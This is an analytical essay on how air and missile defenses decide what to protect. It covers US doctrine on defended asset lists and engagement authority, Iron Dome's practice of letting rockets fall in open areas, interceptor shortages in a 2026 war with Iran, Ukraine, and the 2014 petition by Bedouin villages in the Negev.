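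The list then goes to the area air defense commander, who is in charge of air defense for the whole theater and divides the available units among the assets. The most critical assets may get several layers of defense. For others, passive measures such as hardening, camouflage and dispersal may be enough. If the available units can't defend an asset adequately, the air defense commander should recommend attacking the enemy's launchers instead. The assets that will be defended form the defended asset list, which goes back to the joint force commander for approval. According to the U.S. Air Force, the air defense commander uses the two lists to assign protection missions to units such as Patriot batteries.

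| Decision | Who prepares it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Critical asset list, one per phase | Planning staff, from nominations | Joint force commander |
| Level of protection for each asset | Planning staff, from the scores | Joint force commander |
| Defended asset list | Area air defense commander | Joint force commander |
| Changes to the defended asset list | A board, usually under the deputy area air defense commander | Joint force commander, once the area air defense commander agrees |

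A ranked list contains less information than a set of asset weights. In the earlier example, the town ranks above the village whether the village's weight is 4 or 6, but the best use of three interceptors is to defend the town if the weight is 4 and the village if it is 6. Someone who knew only the ranking couldn't tell which one to defend. The levels of protection supply some of the missing information, because they show how much risk the commander will accept at each place. But they don't settle what to give up when the defense can't meet all of them.

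The lists change during a war as units arrive, interceptors run low, and new phases of the campaign bring new priorities. The Army gives the example of a force that enters a theater through a few ports or airfields. Each is vital at first but may matter much less once others open. People who live around the first port could lose their protection because a second port has opened, even though they are in as much danger as before.

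### Military output or lives

Criticality measures what an asset contributes to the mission. A power station that supplies a headquarters can score high, while an apartment block of the same size may score close to zero. Even where the method covers casualties, people count as a military resource. The Joint Chiefs tell staff to assess how well an asset could recover by considering the time needed to replace personnel and whether other forces could do the same job. By this test, a unit with a trained replacement nearby is a modest loss, however many people die.

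Civilians do appear in the doctrine. The Joint Chiefs' sample critical asset list includes "population centers" in all three phases, whereas seaports and maneuver forces each appear in only two. The list puts air bases above population centers in every phase, though the order may not be a ranking. The Army also lists protecting civilian areas from rockets and mortars among its tasks in stability operations, and its units pass early warning to civilians "where appropriate".

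The list can also include geopolitical assets. The U.S. Army's older handbook *FM 44-100-2* defines these as nonmilitary assets that American, allied or host-nation civil authorities nominate for protection, and which may be political, religious, ethnic, historical or territorial. A shrine or a parliament building could qualify. Because defending such a place may not directly help the military campaign, the Army requires officials at the highest levels to decide its priority.

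The Joint Chiefs define the category more narrowly, as assets whose loss could seriously affect the campaign, break up a coalition or give the enemy a propaganda victory. All three criteria are strategic, so a shrine that a coalition partner cares about qualifies, but an equally sacred one whose worshippers have no influence on the war might not.

The doctrine can account for civilian lives because criticality is relative to the mission, and governments set the mission. If a government orders a commander to keep a city's people alive, the city is critical by definition. Israel's political leaders did something close to this when they ordered that Iron Dome be used to protect towns. A good argument for this arrangement is that it leaves the basic choice with elected officials. But civilians whom the mission leaves out have no separate claim to protection under the scoring method, and an order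 to "protect the population" gives the staff no way to rank one town against another.

### How certain a crew must be before it fires

The lists specify what to defend, and a second set of orders specifies how much evidence a crew needs before it fires. The simplest of these orders are the weapon control statuses (free, tight and hold), which depend on what counts as "hostile" or "friendly". The joint force commander also approves the criteria for these labels, so a change in the definition of "hostile" can change what a crew may shoot at even if the status stays the same.

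The Joint Chiefs divide the decision into three kinds of authority. An officer with identification authority can label a track. One with commit authority can order a battery to track and target it, but firing requires engagement authority. A senior commander may delegate the first two and keep the third, to prevent a junior officer from widening a war by accident. Any delegation of engagement authority must be consistent with the defended asset list, so the list affects who may order a shot as well as where the batteries go. For the ground-based system that defends the United States against long-range ballistic missiles, the authority to fire originates with the president.

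Rules of engagement are orders that state when, and within what limits, forces may fight. They can forbid firing across a border, for example, or at an aircraft beyond visual range. The joint manual calls for the most confident identification possible, but it also lets commanders accept weaker evidence when the danger is great enough. In its example, many aircraft and cruise missiles that may carry weapons of mass destruction attack at once, and commanders may accept a greater risk of hitting their own side to keep even one from getting through.

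This is the threshold $F/(F+H)$ from earlier, with a larger $H$. Suppose the commander who demanded 90 percent certainty learns that the attacker may be carrying a nuclear weapon, and now judges that letting it through would be ten times worse. The threshold drops to 9/19, or about 47 percent, so the silent aircraft that was 72 percent likely to be hostile becomes a target on the same radar evidence.

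Some rules are presumptions. Under procedural identification, crews may assume that an aircraft is hostile if it strays from the agreed routes and nothing else identifies it. A friendly pilot with a damaged aircraft can easily fail that test. Another method extends one aircraft's identity to others flying in formation with it, which the Joint Chiefs call "guilt by association". A presumption in the other direction gives civilian traffic some protection. International air corridors stay open to civilian aircraft, even the enemy's, until the proper authority closes them and notifies pilots.

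Whatever the weapon control status, unit commanders have the right and the obligation to respond in self-defense to a hostile act or a clear demonstration of hostile intent, using no more force than a decisive response requires. Self-defense covers the unit itself, other American forces nearby, and anyone else named in the rules for that mission. A crew under "weapons hold" can fire at an aircraft attacking nearby American troops. If the same aircraft attacks a village, the crew needs an order unless the people who wrote the rules of engagement chose to include the villagers.

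### The duty to protect one's own civilians

Most of the law of war limits the harm an army may do to the other side, and much less of it concerns what a state owes its own people. The main exception is Article 58 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires states, "to the maximum extent feasible", to try to move civilians under their control away from military targets, to avoid putting military targets in or near densely populated areas, and to take other necessary precautions to protect civilians from the dangers of military operations. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers these precautions customary law that binds every state.

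*The Irony of the Iron Dome* (Richemond-Barak and Feinberg, 2016) examines how the law should treat "intelligent defense systems", which it defines as autonomous, strictly defensive systems that predict where a projectile will land, choose whether to intercept it, and protect populated areas from indiscriminate fire. The definition depends on use as well as technology. Patriot batteries that guarded troops in the 1991 Gulf War don't qualify, although the same equipment might if it guarded a city. Ordinary air defenses don't qualify either, because shooting down an aircraft can kill its crew.

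Richemond-Barak and Feinberg find that neither treaties nor customary law deals with such systems directly. They argue that the law should encourage them by treating them as civil defense, a category that already covers measures to protect the population. Their main reason is that these systems save civilians from attacks that are often war crimes. They consider several objections, including that encouraging the systems would amount to admitting that the law had failed to stop the attackers, and that an enemy may respond by firing larger barrages or changing tactics. They accept that escalation is a real risk, and their analysis suggests that deploying Iron Dome can lead to more rockets, but they think the lives saved outweigh this risk.

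Part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They report that civilian deaths per rocket fired fell among both Israelis and Palestinians after Iron Dome arrived, and they prefer this measure because the conflicts lasted from eight days to nearly two months. But if the defense leads the enemy to fire more rockets, deaths per rocket can fall while total deaths rise. For example, if 1,000 rockets killed ten people before the system arrived and 3,000 killed fifteen afterward, deaths per rocket would have halved even though five more people had died.

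Even if their proposal became law, it would give states a reason to guard civilians but would not settle which ones. A state that protected only its capital would still have an intelligent defense system under their definition.

Article 58 offers some support for a duty on states that own such a system to use it. If a battery is ready, interceptors are plentiful and a rocket is heading for an apartment block, firing is clearly feasible, and a state that held fire would need a good reason. Commanders have much more discretion when interceptors are scarce, because states generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. A commander could then justify keeping some interceptors for an air base or for the next day's attack.

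Article 58 gives no rule for dividing protection among civilians, and it isn't obvious what an equal division would be. Giving every town the same number of interceptors would favor people in small towns. Giving every resident the same chance of survival could send most of the interceptors to a few places close to the launch sites. It is easier to justify a narrower duty to protect two communities equally when they face the same danger, have the same number of people and cost the same to defend. Constitutional guarantees of equality and human rights law are a more likely basis for that duty than Article 58. A dispute over Bedouin villages brought the question of unequal protection before an Israeli court.

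### Directive 3000.09 and human judgment

The Pentagon has a separate policy on how much of the decision to use force it may leave to machines. Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, dates from 2012. As of March 2026, its latest update was from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In that version, *DoDD 3000.09* (Department of Defense, 2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous testing of hardware and software, and training for the people who use them.

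Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A Patriot battery therefore meets the definition in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode, although the same software classifies and ranks the targets in both. An article on the military affairs website War on the Rocks points out that the directive doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. Most autonomous weapons need a review by senior officials before development and another before fielding. The 2023 text exempts defensive systems from those reviews if operators supervise them, they target equipment rather than people, and they protect staffed installations or vehicles from sudden or overwhelming attacks. A battery guarding an air base easily fits that description, but it is less clear that one guarding a city does.

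People can disagree about how much human judgment is "appropriate" and when it should happen. The article in War on the Rocks argues that the phrase humans "in the loop" wrongly implies continuous oversight, which even existing conventional weapons lack. It emphasizes the judgment people exercise when they authorize force before deploying a weapon. In air defense, that judgment would include approving the defended asset list, the weapon control status and the switch to automatic mode. A bill before the U.S. Senate (2026) would instead make "continuous and rigorous human oversight" part of the Pentagon's policy, while also directing the Pentagon to use autonomy and AI as much as practicable.

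Judging in advance may be the only practical option against ballistic missiles, but it depends on how well the commander predicts conditions on the ground. If displaced families move into an "open area" after the commander approves the map, the commander has formally exercised judgment over letting a rocket fall there, but without knowing about the families. Continuous oversight could catch the error if the supervisor knew about them and had time to act, but experiments on human supervisors give reasons to doubt that people catch such errors reliably.

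The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it holds commanders responsible for ensuring that the use of AI respects the Constitution and civil liberties. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives. This property is useful but doesn't ensure that the objectives are good, since software that perfectly followed a badly drawn asset list would be fully steerable.

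A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about a rapid rewrite, asking how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing, sped up fielding or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee had by then moved to put the main requirement into law. Its draft of the 2027 defense bill would require the department to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress passed the bill, a defense secretary could no longer drop the requirement by revising the directive, though "appropriate" would be as vague in the statute as it is in the directive.

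CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that people applying the directive focus too much on the drone or missile that delivers the force. It recommends that the Pentagon also treat as a weapon the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. This would matter greatly for air defense, where an interceptor goes only where it is sent and the important choices happen in the computer that classifies tracks and assigns weapons. Under the proposal, the directive's rules on testing and human judgment would clearly cover a program with no launcher of its own that assigned targets to several batteries from a distant command post.

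### What the public can't see

The military classifies its real asset lists because an enemy who knew which places had no defense could aim at them. Some of the method is also unavailable to the public. For details on the two lists, the Joint Chiefs refer readers to a manual that all four services share. Readers need an account on a government network to download the current edition, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023), and its appendices are on a classified network. An outsider can therefore learn that population centers may appear on a critical asset list, but not whether a particular town did, how it ranked against the nearest air base, or what weights produced the ranking.

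Practice can also depart from the manuals. The Joint Chiefs describe their doctrine as authoritative but allow commanders to set it aside in exceptional circumstances, which war often creates. A town on the defended asset list can still go undefended if its battery runs out of interceptors.

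## Wartime records of threats left unintercepted

Governments keep their lists of defended assets secret, but war reveals some of their contents. Residents film interceptors, missiles leave craters, and officials publish or leak totals. When a battery tracks a threat and its commanders choose not to fire, they have accepted the damage the threat may cause. Outsiders can infer the prioritization rules from such cases only if they can tell that the battery held fire on purpose.

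### Iron Dome in November 2012

Iron Dome left most rockets alone during Operation Pillar of Defense, eight days of fighting between Israel and armed groups in Gaza in November 2012. The Israeli military's totals cover 1,506 rockets:

| Outcome | Rockets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landed in open areas | 875 | 58% |
| Intercepted | 421 | 28% |
| Failed at launch | 152 | 10% |
| Hit built-up areas | 58 | 4% |

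Nearly 900 rockets came down on land where the defense treated a hit as harmless, about twice as many as it intercepted. A few of these are probably not evidence about the rule, because Israel had only five batteries by the end of the operation and some rockets will have landed out of their reach.

Israel gave Iron Dome's success rate as about 84 percent. Dividing interceptions by all the rockets gives 28 percent, which is misleading because the batteries never tried to stop most of them. Of the 479 rockets that were either intercepted or hit built-up areas, Iron Dome intercepted 421, or 88 percent. A rate of 84 percent would require a total of about 500, so the official figure may also count some rockets that the interceptors missed but that landed without hitting anything.

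The map also affects the success rate. If 20 of the 58 hits were in a settlement that planners then reclassified as open, the rate would rise from 88 to 92 percent, even though every rocket landed in the same place. A high success rate therefore can't show whether the map is right, which is the question in the later dispute over Bedouin villages in the Negev desert.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, and Richard Lloyd, a warhead engineer, thought that most of the 421 interceptions had failed. They studied videos of the interceptors' smoke trails. An Iron Dome interceptor explodes beside a rocket and sprays it with fragments. Postol and Lloyd argued that the fragments reliably destroy the warhead in the rocket's nose only if the interceptor approaches nearly head-on. In most of the videos, the interceptors came from the side or chased the rocket from behind. Postol concluded that Iron Dome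 destroyed perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the warheads it engaged, or fewer.

If the true rate was 10 percent, more than 370 of the rockets that Israel counted as intercepted came down with their warheads intact. The batteries had fired at those rockets because they were heading for defended places, so a 10 percent rate is hard to reconcile with 58 recorded hits unless the interceptors knocked many rockets off course or the count missed many impacts. Postol credited warnings and shelters for the low number of deaths, but shelters don't reduce the number of impacts. However, the official totals come from the military that operates the system, and the videos may not be typical because they came from bystanders who happened to be filming.

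The dispute hardly affects the count of 875 rockets that fell in open areas, so outsiders can be more confident about Iron Dome's rule for holding fire than about how often its interceptors worked.

### Interceptors used against Iran

Iran's ballistic missiles require much scarcer interceptors than Gaza's rockets do. During the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, American forces helping to defend Israel fired between 100 and 150 THAAD interceptors, CNN reported the next month. Israel also attacked launchers on the ground, which American doctrine recommends when a commander has too few batteries. Its air force claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers within a few days, according to the research institute FPRI (2025). Missiles destroyed on the ground do not need to be intercepted, so counts of interceptions leave out part of the defense.

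The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026. Less than a week later, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that, according to three people familiar with the matter, American forces could be "days away" from having to choose which targets to intercept. The first phase of the war lasted 39 days, until a ceasefire in April, and heavy fighting resumed in July.

*The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026) reported that by April, the Pentagon's internal estimates showed American forces had used more than 1,200 Patriot interceptors at over $4 million each. In late July, *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, Park's analysis for CSIS, put the remaining American stock at under 1,000 Patriot interceptors and about 250 THAAD interceptors. Army Times reported CSIS's estimate that the war had used about 65 percent of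 the Patriots and 38 percent of the THAADs, and noted that the Pentagon had not confirmed these numbers.

Other estimates for THAAD are very different. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. bears brunt of Israel's missile defense, Pentagon assessments show* recounted assessments, described by officials in May, that the United States had fired more than 200 THAAD interceptors to defend Israel alone, roughly half of its total. In August, CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* also put use at about half, while *Did shortage of interceptor missiles stop US strike on Iran?* (Goff, 2026) cited a report that nearly 80 percent had been used. If the United States began the war with about 400 interceptors, as the May figures imply, these estimates leave 80 to 250.

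Estimates vary this much partly because the military doesn't publish its interceptor stocks. Analysts start from purchases and delivery schedules in the budget, but CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory* cautions that these give only a partial picture of what is available at a given time. They then subtract the number they think forces have fired, and any error in that number makes the estimate wrong by the same amount.

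Forecasts have been unreliable too. In March, the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, expected American forces to run out of THAAD interceptors in about a month, according to The Intercept's *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses*, but they still had some in July. CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, published around the time of the April ceasefire, judged that the United States had enough missiles to continue the war in any plausible scenario, and that the danger was in future wars.

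CSIS's view was similar in November. *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026) found some stocks in good shape and a few critically short as President Trump considered resuming the war. By then, the United States had used between a third and two-thirds of its key munitions, according to J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026), which summarizes a CSIS report. The country could fight Iran again, but a war with China was a "great concern".

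The Pentagon has rejected talk of a shortage. In July its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the military "has everything it needs" (quoted in Finley, *The US says it thwarted an Iranian missile attack*, 2026). The administration as a whole has been less consistent. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026), it sometimes denied a shortage and sometimes explained how one had come about.

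Parnell could be right about Iran even if the stocks are too small for anything more. But the government has acted as if interceptors were scarce. It moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East and asked Congress for $95 billion for munitions in the 2027 defense budget. Crissy reported that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned privately that more large-scale fighting could leave dangerously few interceptors in the region. The Army also awarded Lockheed Martin a contract worth up to $58.6 billion for new Patriot interceptors through 2032. Mark Cancian of CSIS told the BBC that a missile funded today takes three or four years to arrive, so a commander who fires one now can't expect a replacement before about 2029.

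### Letting missiles through

CSIS warned in July that American forces might save interceptors by firing fewer at each threat or engaging only the most valuable ones. NBC News reported on July 24 that U.S. forces were already leaving some Iranian missiles and drones unintercepted. A few days later, an anonymous American official confirmed this to The Intercept and blamed the shortage of Patriot and THAAD interceptors. The official said U.S. forces let a missile through only when they judge that the strike won't endanger American lives.

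Iron Dome also lets some rockets fall, but Israel designed it to do so from the start because most rockets from Gaza hit nothing. The official described the American practice as a response to shortage. American forces might have fired an interceptor at a missile heading for an empty hangar in March but not in July, even if the hangar was worth just as much.

Under a rule to protect American lives, defenders can let a missile destroy an unoccupied radar or a parked aircraft, even one that would take years to replace. A rule to protect American forces might cover the aircraft but not an American engineer in a hotel. The official's version puts lives ahead of equipment, as most people would probably want, but losing a radar can lead to deaths later if the next missile arrives undetected.

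It is less clear how the rule treats civilians in Jordan, Kuwait and the other countries that host American bases. The official gave a condition that must be met before U.S. forces let a missile through, but there could be others, such as a requirement that the missile also pose no danger to local people. If there are none, U.S. forces could let through a missile heading for a Jordanian apartment block while intercepting one heading for an American barracks. Host countries also have their own defenses and may still intercept a threat that American crews ignore. Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Iraq all said that they had intercepted drones on July 27.

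Judging that a strike won't endanger lives also requires a threshold, because the risk is rarely zero. The official didn't give one. Suppose crews let a missile pass if it has no more than a 1 percent chance of hitting an occupied building. That risk seems sensible for any one missile. After 50 missiles are let through, though, the chance that at least one has hit an occupied building could be as high as $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39 percent. Missiles that steer make the threshold harder to meet.

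Three American soldiers died after an Iranian strike on July 17 hit a housing unit at a base in Jordan. The available accounts describe a failed defense, and none suggests that anyone let the missile through on purpose. U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, announced the first deaths the next day and said they occurred while its forces "defended against" Iranian missiles, according to The Jerusalem Post. A senior American official said a ballistic missile got through the defenses during a combined barrage of missiles and drones, Crissy reported. Knowingly letting a missile hit occupied housing would also have broken the rule the official described to The Intercept.

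On July 28, four days after the NBC report, Central Command announced that it had intercepted every missile in a new Iranian attack, according to Finley. Every missile that night may have endangered Americans, or commanders may have suspended the practice. The claim could also cover only the missiles that crews tried to stop, the same ambiguity as in Iron Dome's success rate. Central Command didn't give enough detail to tell.

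### Who defended Israel

The United States and Israel drew unevenly on a limited supply of interceptors during the war. According to the Pentagon assessments from May, the United States fired more than 200 THAAD interceptors and more than 100 ship-launched Standard Missiles in defense of Israel. Israel fired fewer than 100 of its Arrow interceptors, which are built for ballistic missiles, and about 90 from David's Sling, its medium-range system. Israel used some of its interceptors against simpler weapons from Yemen and Lebanon. One official told the Washington Post, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the United States had fired about 120 more interceptors than Israel and engaged twice as many Iranian missiles.

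This was largely deliberate. The two governments had agreed beforehand that American high-end interceptors would engage most of the ballistic missiles aimed at Israel. Israel relied more on Iron Dome and David's Sling, using them against groups such as Hezbollah and the Houthis, and kept more of its best interceptors in reserve.

Parnell described the burden as equitable and pointed out that both countries had also used fighter aircraft, counter-drone systems and other defenses. Counting all the defenses each side used could make the division look more even. But interceptors that can stop a ballistic missile are the scarce resource, and by that measure the United States bore most of the burden. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, said the arrangement may have made military sense but warned that other regions could suffer the consequences. Japan and South Korea,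 which rely on American protection, were alarmed.

In effect, the framework was a rule for prioritizing between countries. Protecting Israel at the time meant a greater risk in a future war in Asia. A planning staff scoring assets in only one theater could not have weighed that trade properly, because the people who bear the risk live in another. The published accounts don't explain how the two governments weighed it, or whether they expected, when they made the agreement, to use so many interceptors.

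### How Iran adapted

In the first 11 days of the war, Iran shifted its attacks toward American air defense systems and other equipment that protects American forces, according to Ynetnews' *Iran adapting to war despite leadership strike, US officials say*. Destroying a radar is worth more to an attacker than its price, because a battery may be unable to use its interceptors without one. Iran's Revolutionary Guards later claimed to have hit six Patriot radars between July 8 and 22. Central Command didn't respond when The Intercept asked about the claim.

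Iran also fired fewer missiles at a time than it had in 2025. Israeli officials and independent experts thought it might be trying to run down the defenders' supplies with smaller, steadier attacks, according to 6abc's *As war with Iran stretches on, concerns rise over US interceptor stockpile*. American and Israeli bombing may instead have left Iran with less to fire. American intelligence assessments reported in May found that Iran still had about 70 percent of its prewar missiles, which supports the first explanation, though bombing may have destroyed launchers or blocked access to the remaining missiles.

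Grieco argued that daily launch counts were a poor guide to the war. Using open sources, she found that Iran's hit rate, the percentage of its missiles and drones that struck their targets, had risen over time, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April. Iran would get five hits from 100 missiles at a 5 percent hit rate, but six from 40 missiles at 15 percent. The hit rate can also mislead once defenders start letting missiles through, because a missile that crews allow to destroy an empty hangar counts as a hit even if the defense is working as its commanders intend.

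Later in the war, Iran combined drones with missiles that could change course suddenly. It sent waves of them against three bases in Jordan over five days, forcing American crews to use scarce interceptors, according to a New York Times account cited by The Jerusalem Post. The drones gave crews more to track and shoot at, and the missiles' ability to change course left fewer threats that crews could safely ignore. Iran was also learning from other conflicts, including the war in Ukraine, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2026).

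These tactics exploit a shortage of interceptors and would work against almost any rule. An enemy that knows the rule can also exploit the rule. If American crews fire at every missile that might kill Americans, Iran can aim near a barracks to draw interceptors, or at equipment away from people to hit it without being intercepted. The Revolutionary Guards were already asking people in the region where American forces were, and warning those people to stay at least 1,650 feet from buildings that housed American personnel.

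A small example shows how being predictable can increase a defender's losses. Suppose a commander has one battery and must put it in either the town from the earlier example, with a weight of 10, or the village, with a weight of 4. The enemy has one missile, and the battery stops it with probability 0.8 if it is guarding the place attacked. If the commander always guards the town, the enemy does best to attack the village, and the expected loss is 4. Suppose instead that the commander guards the town with probability $q$ and the enemy can't see which place was chosen. The expected loss is then $10(1 - 0.8q)$ if the enemy attacks the town and $4(0.2 + 0.8q)$ if it attacks the village. These are equal when $q$ is about 0.82, and the expected loss is then about 3.4 whichever place the enemy attacks.

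Keeping the enemy uncertain about the rule reduces the expected loss by about 14 percent, which is useful but small compared with the benefit of having the right weights. An enemy that knows the rule will tend to attack whatever has the lowest weight. If the weights are right, this is a partial success for the defender, since losing the village is better than losing the town. But if the planner used an old census and the village's true weight is 12, the enemy will tend to attack the more valuable place.

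Keeping the rule secret from an enemy also prevents people in the village from learning that the planner has undercounted them. The American practice of letting missiles through became public only because officials talked about it, which informed Iran as well as American voters and the residents of host countries.

### Ukraine

Ukraine has faced a similar shortage for longer, with many large cities and power plants to protect. It doesn't publish the positions of its Patriot batteries, so the public evidence comes from particular attacks. In May 2023, its air force announced that a Patriot had shot down a Kinzhal, a Russian air-launched ballistic missile, near Kyiv. At least one battery was therefore protecting the capital, an obvious priority, but the interception doesn't show how Ukraine ranked other places.

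Russia destroyed the Trypilska power plant, south of Kyiv, in April 2024. President Volodymyr Zelensky told PBS that eleven missiles had flown toward the plant, and that Ukraine had shot down the first seven before running out of interceptors. The other four destroyed the plant, despite an interception rate of 64 percent. If the crews had known that they couldn't stop all eleven, they might have done better to save their interceptors for a site they could protect, which is the reasoning behind preferential defense. But they may not have known how many missiles were coming or where each was heading, and stopping some of them might have left part of the plant standing.

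Zelensky had reason to emphasize the shortage, because he was asking the United States for more weapons at the time. Even if his account is accurate, it doesn't show how highly Ukraine valued the plant. The air defenses there may have had few missiles because commanders had sent the rest to places they considered more important, or because Ukraine had hardly any left.

Foreign governments made part of this choice before Ukraine's commanders could. In March 2026, Democrats in Washington pointed out that the United States had declined to give Ukraine more interceptors because its own supply was low (Finley, 2026, *As Trump says military has plenty of munitions for Iran war*). Interceptors kept in American warehouses or sent to the Middle East can't protect Ukrainian cities. Someone who studied only where Ukraine put its batteries would miss this decision, which may have mattered more to people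 in Kharkiv or Odesa than any ranking made in Kyiv.

### Inferring priorities from what gets through

Economists infer what people value from what they choose, and call the result revealed preference. Something similar is possible here, using the earlier model of holding an interceptor in reserve. Suppose a crew has one interceptor left, the approaching missile will hit a place with weight $V_1$ with probability $q$, and a later one will hit a place with weight $V_2$ with probability $r$. If the interceptor works equally well against both, a crew that maximizes expected value holds fire when

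$$qV_1 < rV_2$$

An outsider who knows that the crew deliberately held fire can infer that this inequality held in the crew's judgment, but any of its four unknowns could explain why. The crew may have put a low weight on the place, expected the missile to miss it, feared a worse attack the next day, or had something more important to protect. Suppose $rV_2$ is 1. The crew would hold fire at a missile with a 90 percent chance of hitting a shed with a weight of 1, and at one with a 4 percent chance of hitting a barracks with a weight of 20, because the products, 0.9 and 0.8, are both below 1. Holding fire in the second case doesn't mean that the crew cared little about the barracks.

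Outsiders usually don't know when a crew held fire on purpose. Against 100 missiles, a selective defense with good interceptors might engage 80 and stop 72, so that 28 get through, 20 by choice and 8 because interceptors missed. A defense that fires at almost everything and often misses might engage 95 and also stop 72, so that 28 again get through, 5 by choice and 23 because interceptors missed. Residents counting explosions couldn't tell the two defenses apart, though they would need different remedies.

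The enemy's aims are also uncertain. If a missile lands in the desert two kilometers from an air base, Iran may have aimed at the base and missed, or fired at open ground to draw an interceptor. If the crew correctly predicted the impact point and held fire, its decision shows only that it didn't consider empty desert worth defending. Analysts who assume the missile was aimed at the base would wrongly conclude that the crew was willing to lose the base.

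Official secrecy makes wartime records harder to assess. Central Command refused to tell The Intercept the number or size of Iranian strikes, and it doesn't comment on battle damage. Definitions can also change during a war. Finley reported that in July the Pentagon moved four dead soldiers and dozens of wounded from its Iran war casualty tally to a new category called "Overseas Operations", on the grounds that the original operation had ended. The change lowers any calculation of deaths per Iranian missile fired since February that uses the Iran war tally.

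If a defense treats similar threats to the same place differently as its stock of interceptors falls, the reason is probably the growing value of the remaining interceptors, not the place's weight. If two similar places face similar threats on the same day and only one gets interceptors, a difference in weight becomes more plausible. Comparing places this way requires records of where batteries stood, what their crews could reach and what their maps showed. Governments seldom release these records unless a court or an auditor asks for them.

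## The dispute over Bedouin villages classed as open areas

In July 2014, residents of Bedouin villages in the Negev desert in southern Israel asked Israel's High Court of Justice to make the state protect them from rockets. Many of these villages don't appear on official planning maps. The residents and the rights groups supporting them believed that Iron Dome treated the villages as open areas and let rockets fall on them. Israeli officials have since given several responses that are hard to reconcile.

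### Villages without official status

The Bedouin of the Negev are Arab citizens of Israel who traditionally moved across the desert with their herds. After 1948, the state built the city of Rahat and six smaller towns and tried to settle the Bedouin there. Many families, only some of them with Ottoman-era documents, instead went back to land they had used before, according to New Lines Magazine's *Unrecognized and Unprotected*. The state recognized 11 of their villages in the early 2000s, but 35 remain unrecognized. The Israel Land Authority says these villages stand on state land, according to MPR News' *When rockets fall, some Israeli citizens have nowhere to hide* (2024).

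An unrecognized village has no approved plan, so its residents can't get building permits. The state demolished 2,580 structures in these villages in 2022, according to *Lack of protection against missiles and rockets in the unrecognized villages* (2023), a position paper by the Negev Coexistence Forum, a local rights group. Many of the homes are corrugated metal shacks.

It isn't clear how many people live there. The Forum gives 80,000 in one passage and about 100,000 in another. The Independent's *Israel didn't give permits to these Bedouin villages to build bomb shelters* put the number at around 90,000 in 2025. Piller (2025), in *Protection Gaps in Arab Localities*, a Hebrew review for the Israel Democracy Institute, gives 120,000. Any count is also soon out of date. According to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Aspects of Governance in the Negev* (2026), the Negev's Bedouin population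 grew sixfold between 1995 and 2023, and by about 20 percent in the last five of those years.

The public record doesn't show how the military built Iron Dome's map. If it used the government's list of recognized localities, an unrecognized village of 2,000 people would appear as empty desert, and the battery wouldn't fire at a rocket headed there, even with full launchers and a perfect prediction of where the rocket would land. If planners worked from aerial photographs or added inhabited places by hand, it wouldn't matter whether the government recognized the village.

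A village could also go undefended because no battery can reach it or because it has a low asset weight. A low weight matters mostly when interceptors are scarce, whereas the open-area label applies throughout the war. The label is therefore the more likely explanation if a lone rocket goes unintercepted on a quiet day with a battery in range, while a low weight is more likely if rockets go unintercepted only during heavy barrages.

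### The petition of 2014

On July 13 or 14, 2014 (accounts differ), during a war between Israel and Hamas, a rocket from Gaza severely injured two sisters, Maram and Asil al-Wakili, in an unrecognized village. *Israel's Iron Dome doesn't cover Bedouins*, an article on the pro-Palestinian website The Electronic Intifada, reports that the army told the newspaper Haaretz their home was in an "open area" that didn't qualify for Iron Dome protection. The army said it deployed Iron Dome first to protect strategic sites such as air bases and energy plants, and then according to population density. Small, isolated settlements had lower priority.

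That answer mixes two explanations, a label on a map and a decision about where to put batteries. The activist Gadi Algazi disputed the second, telling Haaretz that the unrecognized villages were three times the size of the average Jewish settlement around Beersheba, the region's main city. If so, a rule based on population should have favored them, unless the people applying it hadn't counted the residents.

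The girls' uncle, other residents and several rights groups petitioned the High Court on July 16, mainly for portable concrete shelters. At a hearing the next day, state officials called protecting the villages a low priority because few rockets fell there, and advised residents to lie on the ground, according to the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (2014), whose lawyers argued the case. The officials refused to say whether Iron Dome covered the villages.

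The state argued that portable shelters protected people less well than underground shelters or reinforced rooms, and that at about 50,000 shekels each they were beyond the priorities of the Home Front Command, the military body responsible for civil defense (The Jerusalem Post's *High Court rejects petition demanding bomb shelters in southern Beduin villages*). The cost was a real objection. At 20 people per shelter, 100,000 residents would need 5,000 shelters, which would cost 250 million shekels. Scattered homes would need more because people have only a short time to reach a shelter.

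On July 19, a rocket killed Auda al-Wadj, 32, in a village near Dimona and wounded four members of his family, including a three-month-old girl. The petitioners asked for an immediate ruling, and the court gave a partial judgment the next afternoon.

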